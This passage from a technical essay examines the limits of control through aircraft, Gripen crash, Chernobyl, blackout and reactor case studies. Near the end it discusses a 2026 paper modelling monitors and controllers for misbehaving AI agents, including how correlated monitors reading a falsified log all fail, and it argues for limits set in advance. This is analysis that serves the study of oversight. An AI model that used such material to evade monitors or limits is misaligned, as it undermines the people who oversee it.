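| Mach 0.90 at 8,000 ft | Backup | 5.18 | 1.62 | 2.0 | 35° |

All six peaks are above the formula's minimum, and the phase margin at Mach 0.90 is the predicted 35 degrees. But that phase margin makes the main control laws look better than they are. With a peak of 2.7, *L* comes within 0.37 of −1, and a loop with a flat peak that high would have a phase margin of only 21 degrees. At Mach 0.70, the main control laws have a peak of 1.8 but still reach 45 degrees, which confirms that a loop with a high peak can meet the standard.

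Grauer found 40 radians per second a suitable value for the available bandwidth, but NASA's records contradicted both reasons given for it. The structure began to bend at about 70 radians per second, not 40. The computer did run at 80 cycles a second, but it alternated between pitch and the other axes, so each got 40 updates a second, which was fast enough by the usual rules of thumb. The slowest important part was the actuator, which came from the F-16 fighter. Its response began to fall off at about 20 radians per second.

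Grauer assembled the backup control laws for Mach 0.70 in stages to see how a loop with this actuator could reach a bandwidth of 40. With only the basic controller, actuators and airframe, the bandwidth was about 25. The pitch sensor and the filters that block structural vibration added lag, which cut the bandwidth to about 16 and the phase margin from 40 degrees to 25. Finally, Grauer added a lead network, a filter that offsets some of the lag by responding partly to how fast a signal is changing. It raised the bandwidth to about 40 and the phase margin to 39 degrees.

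At all three stages, the integral of ln *S* was 9.5872, which is π times the unstable pole of 3.0517. This is more a check on the arithmetic than an experiment, because the theorem must hold in any linear model that meets its conditions. But it does show that the lead network let the designers spread the same total over a wider band.

The X-29 models show that it can be misleading to describe the available bandwidth, as Stein did, as a property of the hardware that is fixed before anyone designs a controller. If an engineer had taken the actuator's 20 radians per second as the limit, the formula would have given a peak of at least 2.26 for the pole of 5.18 in the table, even with *Ω*₁ at zero. The backup control laws have a peak of 2.0, so the calculation would have ruled out a loop that engineers built.

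At the X-29's design point, the formula gives a phase margin of about 19 degrees if the available bandwidth is 20, 34 degrees if it is 40, and 43 degrees if it is 70, the frequency at which the structure starts to bend. The practical limit on phase margin therefore depends on the available bandwidth, which engineers have to estimate and can partly change by designing the controller differently.

The hardware still limits the bandwidth. A lead network can't extend it indefinitely, because it also amplifies sensor noise and structural vibration. Grauer estimated the bandwidth by fitting the simple shape to each model's sensitivity, which measures how much of the hardware's range a particular controller uses, so the full range may be wider. The figure of 40 is also uncertain, since the fits to the six models ranged from 16 to 39, and a single curve through all six peaks gave about 21.

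### The X-59

The newer aircraft was the X-59, which Lockheed Martin built for NASA to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a loud boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1 per second, roughly half the X-29's. But its structure also starts to bend at about half the X-29's frequency, around 33 radians per second. This leaves too narrow a frequency range for the simple lead network that had helped the X-29.

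The X-59 uses the same actuator as the X-29, so Grauer tried an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second, with a performance bandwidth between 1 and 10. For the worst pole, the formula then gives a peak between 1.5 and 2.2. This range was too low for the 203 models of the aircraft in its least stable configuration, and the formula did not reproduce how their peaks varied with the pole. Fitting the sensitivity at a single design point didn't help, because two versions of the assumed shape gave bandwidths of 16 and 31. The real sensitivity curve had a sharper peak than either version because handling requirements constrained it at low frequencies and the actuator and structure constrained it at high frequencies.

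The formula gives only a minimum, so higher peaks don't refute it, but they make it a poor guide to whether an aircraft is safe enough. When Grauer calculated the margins directly from the models, they were acceptable, though by a relaxed standard. The X-59 had difficulty meeting the general military requirements in parts of its flight range, and engineers had set lower ones for it because the general figures are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life. Grauer concludes that the simple calculation offers useful insight but is too imprecise to replace detailed models and simulations.

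According to NASA, the X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later. This is close to the design point Grauer had analysed, Mach 1.39 at 52,300 feet. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reports more than 40 flights by the end of October 2026.

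The flights have mostly gone as the models predicted. Some manoeuvres during the subsonic tests set off cockpit alerts, and engineers planned to adjust the alert thresholds, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA prepares X-59 for first supersonic flight after completing subsonic testing*. The alerts did not affect safety. dpa-AFX reported in *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* that after 25 flights, the aircraft's motion closely matched the simulations, with no unexpected instability or excessive vibration.

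This is good evidence for the models used to calculate the margins, but less direct evidence for the margins themselves. An aircraft can follow its model closely in ordinary flight and still have little tolerance for a fault or an unexpected delay. Frequency sweeps like those on the X-29 would test that tolerance more directly.

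## Accidents in aircraft, reactors and power grids

The X-29 finished its flight tests without an accident. Saab's JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter of the same period, crashed in 1989 and 1993, both times after corrections turned into growing oscillations. Most accidents like these combine a real limit with somebody's mistake, so they don't by themselves show that some machines are beyond control. Separating the limit from the mistake takes a detailed inquiry.

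### The Gripen crashes

According to Stein, the Gripen diverged about half as fast as the X-29, which is still too fast for a pilot to control unaided. A computer keeps the aircraft stable by moving the same control surfaces that the pilot uses to manoeuvre. If the pilot's commands already move those surfaces as fast as they can go, the computer can't also use them to stabilise the aircraft.

A surface moving at its top speed also responds late. To follow a sine-wave command of amplitude *A* and angular frequency *ω*, the surface must reach a speed of *Aω*. If its top speed *R* is half of that or less, it always moves at *R*, and after the command reverses, it continues in its old direction until its position matches the command. It therefore lags the command by the angle whose cosine is π*R*/(2*Aω*). The lag is 38 degrees when the command requires twice the top speed, and 51 degrees when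 it requires two and a half times.

*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (1997), by the Saab engineers Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin for a fighter of this kind. The comparison is rough, because the control surface's movements also get smaller, but lags of this size can clearly use up most of the margin. A pilot who sees the aircraft respond late tends to push harder, which requires the surface to move faster and lengthens the lag. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation.

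The first Gripen crash happened during a landing in February 1989. As the newsletter Aerogrammet (1989) reported, investigators found that the aircraft had entered a growing pitch oscillation because the pilot moved the stick more than the control system's designers had assumed. Saab redesigned the control laws. On 8 August 1993, the same pilot was displaying a production Gripen over central Stockholm when it went out of control.

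*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, reconstructs the second crash from the flight recorders. The pilot was making a slow turn at about 300 km/h, slightly lower and with the nose slightly higher than the display rules allowed. At that angle an automatic trim function switched itself off, so he had to hold the stick two degrees to the right. To roll level, he moved the stick about as far as he had in practice, but because it started further over, it briefly reached its full travel and the aircraft rolled faster than he expected.

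The pilot's corrections drove the control surfaces to their top speed, and the aircraft responded with increasing delay. Because of this delay, when he pulled back to level the nose, the stabilising program was moving the surfaces in the same direction. The nose shot up, and even with the stick fully forward the surfaces could not bring it down. The aircraft went out of control about 2.5 seconds after the end of the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city, where about 15 people reported injuries, mostly minor.

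The cockpit had a warning for this condition, but it reached the pilot about two seconds after the control surfaces first hit their speed limit, which was too late. One second of that delay was deliberate, to reduce false alarms. A few months earlier, evaluators had found the warning distracting and recommended making it less sensitive or removing it.

An engineer had also found the underlying fault during simulator tests of the software, by making the aircraft stall with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot repeated the result with more difficulty and judged the margins sufficient because pilots don't normally fly like that. The report was closed with the note "No action". Statens haverikommission called this judgement reasonable but thought the finding deserved deeper analysis, because Saab's landing studies had shown that handling deteriorated quickly once the control surfaces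 were moving as fast as they could.

The simulator was a poor guide to how pilots fly. Saab had scored how much three test pilots moved the stick in real and simulated landings with similar turbulence. The scores were 14 in the air and 10 in the simulator for one pilot, 24 and 7 for another, and 11 and 2 for the third. The simulator had a crude picture, did not move, and did not frighten the pilots.

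The control surfaces could move only so fast, and as with any unstable machine with bounded actuators, there was a point beyond which nothing could bring the aircraft back. The software let the pilot reach that point. The Swedish investigators visited the French procurement agency overseeing the Rafale, another unstable fighter. French engineers had recorded how pilots moved the stick in the simulator, replayed those movements by computer across the whole range of flight conditions, and looked for every case in which the aircraft came near a physical limit. They then changed the software to restrict the pilot's commands in those cases, accepting some loss of performance. This method addresses exactly what went wrong in Stockholm. The agency said that the Rafale had no problem with pilot-induced oscillations, though it was describing its own project.

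Saab's remedy was similar. Flight International reported that the new software used 11 filters to limit stick commands as the surfaces approached their top speed and to remove the delay when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. The lag calculated above doesn't build up if a surface reverses with the stick instead of first catching up with the old command. According to Stein, this second redesign succeeded. The crashes are therefore good evidence that actuator speed limits what a pilot can safely command, but they don't show that the Gripen was uncontrollable.

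### The Chernobyl reactor

When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom can split and release more neutrons. In a reactor of the Chernobyl type, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split other atoms. Water flowing through tubes in the graphite carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and the extra heat boils more water.

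Engineers say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient, where the voids are steam bubbles. The graphite does most of the moderating, and the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. Stein explained the effect by saying that water was "apparently a better moderator than steam", which is backwards because a better moderator would strengthen the reaction.

The size of the void coefficient depended on how the staff ran the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, is a review by a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reports that the design documents gave the coefficient as negative, but later calculations found this was true only with fresh fuel. In a core that had been running for some time, losing all the water would have added reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed neutron fraction. Reactivity equal to that fraction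 is enough for the reaction to grow without waiting for the small share of neutrons that emerge late, and power can then multiply far too quickly for control rods that take seconds to move. Pulling out control rods made the coefficient larger still.

The accident began with a test of whether unit 4's turbine could keep the water pumps running while it slowed down after losing its steam. At 00:28 on 26 April 1986, while the staff were switching between control systems, the reactor's power fell to 30 megawatts, about 1 per cent of its full output. They raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods, and withdrew more as xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. The pumps were moving so much water that it entered the core close to boiling.

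At 01:23:04 the staff cut the steam to the turbine, and four of the eight pumps began to slow. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later alarms showed power rising too fast and already above 530 megawatts. The log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

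From curves of the final power rise, Stein estimated that the reactor had an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 per second, which makes it about as unstable as a three-metre stick balanced on end. That isn't high, since the X-29 flew for years with a pole three or four times as large and people can balance a three-metre stick by hand. On this account, the accident happened because the control rods were too slow for the reactor. They took 18 seconds to go all the way in. If they needed even one second to start reducing power, the pole multiplied by the delay was 1.5 to 2, which is three to four times the limit of one half that Ruth and colleagues recommend.

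Stein's estimate is shaky, though. The Soviet experts' 1986 account of the final part of the sequence relied heavily on a computer model fitted to sparse and inaccurate data, and later analysis has replaced that account. The growth rate also includes the effect of the rods, which were probably making things worse at the time.

Each emergency rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the lower column of water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown at first sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to cross the seven-metre core, an average speed of about 0.4 metres a second. If they moved steadily, they had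 travelled about 1.2 metres when the alarms came on, almost exactly the length of the water column.

In linear control theory, an actuator that first pushes the wrong way is a sign of a right-half-plane zero, as is the blind spot of a person who balances a stick while watching only its middle. Pushing harder or sooner makes the initial error larger. INSAG-7 also corrects other parts of the story, as the table shows. In fairness to Stein, the IAEA's advisers had accepted most of the Soviet version in 1986.

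| | Stein's account | IAEA, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | Not forbidden, though it should have been |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | An operator forgot to engage the automatic power hold | Cause unknown, with no operator error as such |
| Disabled shutdown signals | Left on, they would have saved the plant | The turbine signal probably would not have, and procedures allowed staff to block it |
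| Emergency rods | Too little effect, too slowly | Slow, and at first they increased the reaction |

These corrections shift much of the blame from the operators and control equipment to the reactor itself. Pressing the shutdown button is the right response when something looks wrong, but in this reactor it may have set off the explosion. The operators also had little chance of knowing the reactor's state. At low power they relied on detectors outside the core at mid-height, while the reaction was running almost independently in the top and bottom halves. They might also have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

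The most important figure was the number of rods still effectively in the core, which was supposed to stay at 15 or more. The instruments that calculated it were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators let the figure fall below the minimum. They thought it mattered for keeping the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that it affected the void coefficient. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes but made none.

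Accounts differ on what started the final surge. According to the World Nuclear Association's sequence of events, the slowing pumps may have let water boil at the bottom of the core, or the rods may have triggered the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow fell by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator coped without a rise in power. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design. A simulation by D'Angelo (1997) reproduced the first seconds of the rod effect described in INSAG-7, but could not account for the high-power signals that followed.

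Whichever came first, control was already severely limited at 01:23:40, because the only fast way to shut the reactor down increased the reaction before reducing it. No law of physics requires a reactor to have rods that behave this way, or to gain power as its water boils, and engineers later modified both features in the surviving reactors.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power. In *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another while the voltage rose. In a more familiar kind of blackout, the grid has too little power and the voltage or frequency falls.

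Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Generators can supply or absorb it, and so can inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. If the network has more reactive power than it can absorb, the voltage rises, and generators and inverters disconnect to prevent damage. Losing a unit that was absorbing reactive power raises the voltage further. Losing one that was sending power along heavily loaded lines does too, because the lines then carry less power, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. The higher voltage then causes the next unit to disconnect.

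The final stage took about a minute and a half, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*. Control room staff probably could not have worked out what was happening and called power stations in that time. Once the cascade was under way, only automatic equipment already in place could have stopped it.

The final report by ENTSO-E (2026) lists many interacting causes, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, rapid cuts in generators' output, and disconnections in Spain. Experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout chaired the 49-member panel, which also included regulators. Grid operators have a stake in how blackouts are explained, but the finding that voltage control failed reflects badly on them.

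The blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). That distinction depends on what the rules let solar and wind plants do. In a statement carried by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations said of voltage control that renewables "were not legally allowed to participate" at the time. That left voltage control to other power stations and equipment on the network.

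The associations were defending their members, but a later rule change supports their argument. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that on 12 June, 45 days after the blackout, the Spanish authorities amended Operational Procedure 7.4 so that renewable plants could help control voltage. In terms of Ashby's law, the earlier rule had excluded responses that some of the equipment could have supplied. Plants must still be set up to use the amendment before it has any effect on voltage, but it shows that this part of the problem resulted from a regulatory choice.

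Solar equipment did contribute in another way, as manufacturers' data showed that many small inverters had tripped because of high voltage. Enlit World reports that such inverters can be sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the main transmission lines is within limits. Operators watching the transmission grid could therefore lose generation without seeing a dangerous reading. This is a limit on what operators know, and better measurements or less sensitive inverters would ease it.

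The panel made recommendations on each of the causes, most of them about voltage control. The recommendations listed by Digital Substation also include more instruments that take precisely timed measurements across the grid, automatic detection of oscillations, and tests every three years of whether power stations can restart without outside electricity. More measurements are needed partly because investigators had too few from the day of the blackout to reconstruct the oscillations fully. The causes were mainly missing capabilities and badly matched settings, so the blackout is weak evidence that a grid of this kind is uncontrollable.

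### How much a case can prove

Explanations of an accident can change a lot while the facts of what happened stay much the same. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers found it plausible that an unlikely series of violations by the staff had caused the Chernobyl accident. In 1992 they put far more weight on the reactor's design. Their first information had come from officials of the state that built the reactor, and they had warned at the time that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. An early official account is therefore weak evidence about causes, especially when it comes from an organisation that shares the responsibility.

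Investigators who study only failures can misjudge what caused them. The Gripen pilot had flown about 50 displays in the aircraft. The recording of his practice flight shows nearly the same stick movement as in his last display, but with no harm done. Comparing the two flights suggests that the two-degree offset and the larger command it produced made the difference. Someone who studied only the last display might instead blame the size of his stick movement. Most accidents lack such a good record of uneventful operation.

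Accident reports are most useful for showing which assumptions were wrong. Saab's engineers twice underestimated how much pilots would move the stick. Chernobyl's designers assumed that the reactor would never enter the conditions in which inserting a control rod sped up the reaction.

To prove that no controller could have prevented an accident, investigators would need to know the machine's exact state at some moment and calculate everything its actuators could have done from there. The Gripen inquiry comes closest, because the recorders survived and a simulator repeatedly reproduced the crash. Its evidence strongly suggests that nobody could have saved the aircraft once it had stalled at that height. A few seconds earlier, however, letting go of the stick or moving it more gently would probably have prevented the crash, according to Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash*.

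The best evidence of what another controller could have done comes from trying one on the same machine. Saab's new software had completed 30 test flights when Flight International described it. That is too few to rule out a rare fault, so the years of service that followed are stronger evidence. Chernobyl allows no such comparison because Soviet engineers changed both the surviving reactors and the way staff ran them. The later record therefore cannot show whether better operation alone would have been enough.

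## Changing the machine so that it needs less control

The Chernobyl reactor gained power as its water boiled, and the operators' only fast way of stopping it at first increased the power further. Engineers can build a reactor that loses power when it overheats. On 3 April 1986, 23 days before the accident, a team in Idaho tested one by cutting off its cooling at full power and leaving its control rods where they were.

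### The EBR-II tests

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) began producing power in 1964. At full power it produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 20 megawatts of electricity. The core and main pumps sat in a large tank of liquid sodium, which served as the coolant, and a second sodium loop carried heat from the tank to the steam generator. The fuel was a uranium alloy rather than the ceramic oxide most reactors use.

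*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes 19 tests in which the coolant flow failed. The team worked up from 17 per cent power in May 1985, comparing the measured temperatures with their predictions before going further. The last test simulated a power cut at the plant. The operators brought the reactor to full power, put a small auxiliary pump on its battery, and bypassed the automatic trips that normally drop the control rods when the flow fails. Then they switched off the main pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. A separate trip for overheating stayed armed as a backup, but the reactor shut down without it.

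As the flow fell, the sodium in the core grew hotter and the core expanded. More neutrons then escaped without splitting an atom, so the reaction slowed. The temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped. In an account by Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor, Planchon recalled that the temperature settled near its normal level within ten minutes. The core was undamaged.

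The peak temperature depended heavily on how gradually the pumps stopped. Allowing for uncertainty, the team had predicted that the hottest fuel cladding, the steel tube around the fuel, would reach at most 802 °C. For full-power tests in which the pumps took 300 and 600 seconds to stop, the cautious upper estimates were 672 °C and 604 °C. The sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the central predictions. Because 802 °C was above the usual fuel limit of 715 °C, the team justified a higher limit for short periods by heating fuel in a furnace and by running one assembly hot until its cladding leaked, which released some gas but did no other harm.

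In the second test, the team removed the heat sink by stopping the second sodium loop. Almost no heat could leave the tank, so the sodium entering the core grew warmer. Bringing EBR-II from zero to full power took reactivity equal to 0.30 of the delayed neutron fraction, and each degree Celsius of warming at the inlet removed about 0.0072 of that same fraction. A rise of 0.30/0.0072, or about 42 °C, was therefore enough to shut the reactor down. (The paper gives 0.0022 per degree Celsius, an error in converting from Fahrenheit.) The temperature at the top of the core fell from the start because the power dropped faster than the incoming sodium warmed.

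### Why metal fuel helped

When a reactor's power falls, its fuel cools, which restores some reactivity. After the pumps stop, the sodium has to stay hot enough to cancel that gain. Let *A* be the part of the 0.30 that depends on power alone, and *B* the part that depends on how much the sodium heats up as it crosses the core. If the inlet temperature hasn't changed, the two effects balance at near-zero power when the sodium's temperature rise across the core is 1 + *A*/*B* times its normal value.

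In EBR-II, *B* made up at least 85 per cent of the total of *A* and *B*. *A*/*B* was therefore at most 0.15/0.85, so the temperature rise would settle no more than about 18 per cent above normal. If *A* and *B* had been equal, it would have doubled. Metal conducts heat well, so metal fuel runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it and adds little reactivity when it cools. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter, so Planchon and colleagues expect a reactor that burns it to respond much less favourably. They calculate that large metal-fuelled reactors would behave like EBR-II, but EBR-II was small.

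This behaviour made other equipment less important. *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1997) reports that EBR-II needed no emergency electricity to protect its core, and that none of its pumps or valves had to meet the standard for safety equipment. The fuel still gave off heat after the chain reaction stopped, but natural circulation could carry it away.

The tests also had limits. Planchon and colleagues calculated that if a control rod had started to withdraw during a loss-of-flow test, it could easily have overpowered the effect of expansion, so the team cut power to the rod motors beforehand. If both pumps had stopped abruptly in one of the higher-power tests, the reactor would have needed its backup trip. The slow stop itself depended partly on control, because new electronics kept each pump connected to its spinning generator and used the generator's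 stored energy to keep the sodium moving.

### How engineers altered the Chernobyl-type reactors

The surviving reactors of the Chernobyl type, called RBMKs, needed changes to the core as well as to the rods. Their void coefficient had become strongly positive largely for economic reasons. A new core contained many fixed absorbers, which the staff removed as the fuel aged to get more energy out of it. A Soviet commission's report, published by the IAEA in 1992, gives measurements from the first Leningrad reactor. Losing all the water changed the reactivity by −0.22 times the delayed neutron fraction when the core held 211 absorbers, and by +5.1 times that fraction when 32 were left.

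The table combines figures from the IAEA and the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all the water, in multiples of the delayed neutron fraction | 4 to 5 | about 1 |
| Rods effectively in the core in steady running | 26–30 | 43–48 |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Time to insert the emergency rods fully | 18 s | 12 s |
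| Extra fast-acting rods | none | 24, in under 2.5 s |

Engineers put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core. These and the extra control rods absorbed some of the neutrons that the water had been absorbing, so losing the water had less effect. The richer fuel made up for the neutrons lost to the absorbers and lowered the void coefficient further. New control rods no longer left a column of water below them for the graphite to push out, so inserting them no longer caused an initial surge in reactivity.

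The old emergency rods were slow because they had to push through water in a narrow channel. The 24 fast rods drop through gas, while a thin film of water cools the channel wall. In tests at two plants, they removed reactivity equal to more than twice the delayed neutron fraction in under 2.5 seconds. That is well above what a complete loss of water now adds, but less than half of what the same loss added in 1986, so the fast rods alone could not have offset it in time. In this case, redesigning the core made the problem small enough for a controller that engineers could build.

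The evidence for these changes is reasonably good. Much of what the IAEA's advisers reported came from Soviet officials, but the Soviet report includes measurements from each operating reactor. The coefficient is still positive, and the advisers warned that plants would lose the benefit of the richer fuel if they used it to run each load for longer. Engineers later added erbium, an absorber that gets used up as the fuel burns. According to *RBMK Uranium-Erbium Fuel* (Fedosov, 2018), research in the late 1980s and early 1990s had identified this as the best way to lower the coefficient.

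### Walking without a controller

A mechanical design can also correct errors without measuring them. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer described a machine that walks down a gentle slope with nothing steering it. Its legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy it loses whenever a foot lands. McGeer's first version had straight legs and needed small motors to fold its feet out of the way, but a later one with knees needed no motors.

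A wheel with its rim removed shows why such a gait can be stable. Suppose the wheel has six spokes and all its mass is at the hub. When a new spoke lands without bouncing, the hub changes direction by 60 degrees and keeps cos 60°, or half, of its speed, and so a quarter of its kinetic energy. On a given slope, rolling on to the next spoke adds a fixed amount of energy, *E*. If the wheel has kinetic energy *K* just after one landing, it has (*K* + *E*)/4 just after the next. The energy after landing settles at *E*/3, because each landing cuts any deviation from that value to a quarter of its size.

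The six-spoked wheel, however, keeps going only on slopes steeper than about 10 degrees, because on gentler ones it is too slow to get over the next spoke. A wheel with twelve spokes needs a slope of just over one degree, but each landing reduces a deviation only to three quarters of its previous size. Neither wheel can roll for long on level ground, and the only way to set its speed is to change the slope or the wheel. A hard enough backward shove stops either one.

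Adding small motors overcomes some of these limits. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), Collins, Ruina and colleagues described a robot built at Cornell University that walked on level ground using 0.2 joules to move each newton of its weight one metre, about the same as a person. They estimated that Honda's ASIMO, which controlled its joints closely throughout each step, used 3.2 joules. ASIMO could do far more, including climbing stairs, so the comparison shows only how much energy a suitable body can save on one task.

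### Choosing the machine and its controller together

Engineers traditionally design a machine first and its controller afterwards. In control co-design they choose both together, because the best machine may depend on what its controller can do. For example, Stein's formula gives the X-29 aircraft a peak sensitivity of 1.73, but a 45-degree phase margin requires a peak of 1.31. A control engineer who receives the finished aircraft cannot change its unstable pole or its available bandwidth to reach that figure. The aircraft's designers could have cut the pole from 6 per second to about 2.5, raised the bandwidth from 40 radians per second to about 82, or made smaller changes to both, with a pole of 4 and a bandwidth of 58.

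Co-design has produced measurable gains, at least in simulation. *Multidisciplinary Dynamic Optimization of Horizontal Axis Wind Turbine Design* (Deshmukh and Allison, 2016) simulates a wind turbine whose structure and controller both affect how much energy it captures and how much load it bears. Optimizing the two together gave up to 8 per cent more energy a year than optimizing them one after the other. That is a gain in output, so it doesn't by itself show that co-design makes machines safer.

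### What a stable design costs

Making an aircraft stable without a computer adds drag and weight. If the tail has to push down with a force equal to 5 per cent of the aircraft's weight, the wings must lift 105 per cent of the weight. The drag caused by lift grows with the square of the lift, so it rises by about 10 per cent. RBMK plants similarly have to buy more enriched fuel, and absorbers capture some of the extra neutrons.

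Built-in safety also covers only the conditions that the machine's physics can handle. EBR-II reduced its own power when the cooling failed, but thermal expansion could not have overcome the withdrawal of a control rod. The conditions covered can still be broad, since the same response to high temperature works for a failed pump, a broken controller or a power cut. But engineers cannot use a machine's success against loss of cooling to predict how it will behave in a different kind of accident.

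Designers can choose only the properties they can specify. "Lose power as the core gets hotter" is easy to state in physical terms and to test, but "never do anything harmful" is not. Even a formal proof shows only that a program meets its written specification. A design can also have properties that nobody asked for, some of them good. Sackett explains that EBR-II's designers put the reactor in a tank of sodium because they were worried about leaks, but the tank also gave operators much more time to react to a loss of cooling. The RBMK's emergency rods also had an unintended property, which engineers found only by testing.

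### Harm that nobody can undo

Control during operation works best against harm that can be repaired later. If a coding program damages a copy of some files, its user can restore the originals. Nothing useful can be done after irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, argue in the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that only limits fixed in advance can reduce the risk of irreversible harm from AI agents.

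In their model, an agent starts to misbehave and its risk drifts towards a limit, for instance because a trading position keeps growing. Monitors check at intervals, and a controller can slow the agent down or reverse what it has done. When the harm is reversible, the controller succeeds if detection and reaction together take less time than the risk takes to reach the limit. The expected detection time is Δ(½ + ln(1/*α*)/*D*), where Δ is the time between checks, *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms, and *D* measures how clearly each check separates bad behaviour from good. With a check every minute, *α* = 0.001 and *D* = 0.5, detection takes about 14 minutes, and checking twice as often halves that time.

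Extra monitors help less if they share a weakness. For example, five programs that read the same falsified log will all be wrong. When the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of *r*, averaging *N* of them leaves a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N* of a single monitor's error variance. If *r* is one half, even an unlimited number of monitors removes only half of the variance.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring does not change the probability of irreversible harm. They assume that the harmful act happens in an instant, at an average rate Λ. Its probability over a period *T* is then 1 − *e* to the power −Λ*T*, whatever the monitors and the controller do. If Λ is 1 per cent a year, the probability over ten years is about 9.5 per cent.

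The conclusion follows, but only because they also assume that nothing the controller does can change Λ. That assumption is very nearly the conclusion itself. Their simulation cannot test it, because the simulation draws the time of the catastrophe independently of the controller.

They defend the assumption by pointing out that nobody can react in time to an event that takes no time. But a controller can react to earlier signs of trouble. Suppose operators switch the agent off for good after five of the ten years because it has started to behave oddly. An agent that isn't running can't send a payment, so the probability falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee list halting the agent among the controller's powers, yet under their assumption it has no effect on the risk.

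They do consider acts that take time, such as a payment that can be cancelled for an hour before it becomes final. They accept that control is possible in such cases, but count the forced delay as prevention because someone built it in beforehand. But the delay prevents nothing unless someone is watching and ready to cancel the payment. In this example, the limit set in advance and the control during operation depend on each other.

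The proof is therefore weak support for fixing limits in advance. The practical examples are much better support. A firm can set a maximum order size at the gateway to the exchange, or give a coding agent read-only access to a database that it must never delete. Each measure prevents the harmful act without anyone having to predict when the agent will attempt it. The earlier result about actuators of limited strength supports the same policy more firmly, because it proves rather than assumes that a machine past a certain point cannot be brought back. Designers can also make some harm reversible. For example, if they keep a recent backup of a database where the agent can't reach it, deleting the original is an inconvenience rather than a disaster.

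### Whether design is control exercised earlier

Design could be described as control at a distance. Someone who puts a ball in a bowl wants it to stay in the middle and reliably gets that result, which meets Chin and colleagues' definition of control. Designers also use feedback, though more slowly than a controller does. The EBR-II team started testing at low power and compared the measurements from each test with their predictions before running the next. Ashby's law constrains designers too, since a designer who hasn't thought of a disturbance will provide a response to it only by luck.

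The boundary also depends on the timescale. RBMK staff can replace fuel while the reactor is running, and in the past they gradually removed absorbers as they did so. The number of absorbers is therefore fixed for an operator handling an emergency that lasts seconds, but a manager planning the next year's fuel can adjust it in response to measurements.

However, a designer usually cannot steer the machine. Dennett's definition requires a controller to be able to drive the machine into any of its normal states, and the bowl's maker can't do that once somebody else owns it. A controller can also respond to the disturbance that actually occurs, while a designer has to choose the response before knowing what the disturbance will be.

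When EBR-II overheated, the metal expanded where it was hot. This happened without a sensor sending a reading or a program choosing an action, so a late signal or broken wire couldn't prevent it. Leong and Doyle's bound on noise and the data-rate theorem both become more demanding as the unstable pole grows, but a designer who removes the instability doesn't have to meet either of them.

This second view is more useful for questions about limits, because the theorems assume a fixed machine and limit what a controller can do with it. People may still prefer to call design a kind of control, but proving a limit on control in that wider sense would require a proof that also covers changes to the machine. Bode's integral applies to every linear controller for a given unstable aircraft, but it doesn't show whether someone could build a stable one.

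## Experiments and incidents with learned AI models

Design and control are harder to separate for a learned model than for an aircraft, whose designers finish their work before the pilot takes off. A model's developers choose what it is trained on but do not fully determine what it learns, and its users can change its behaviour a great deal by what they type.

### Training as design

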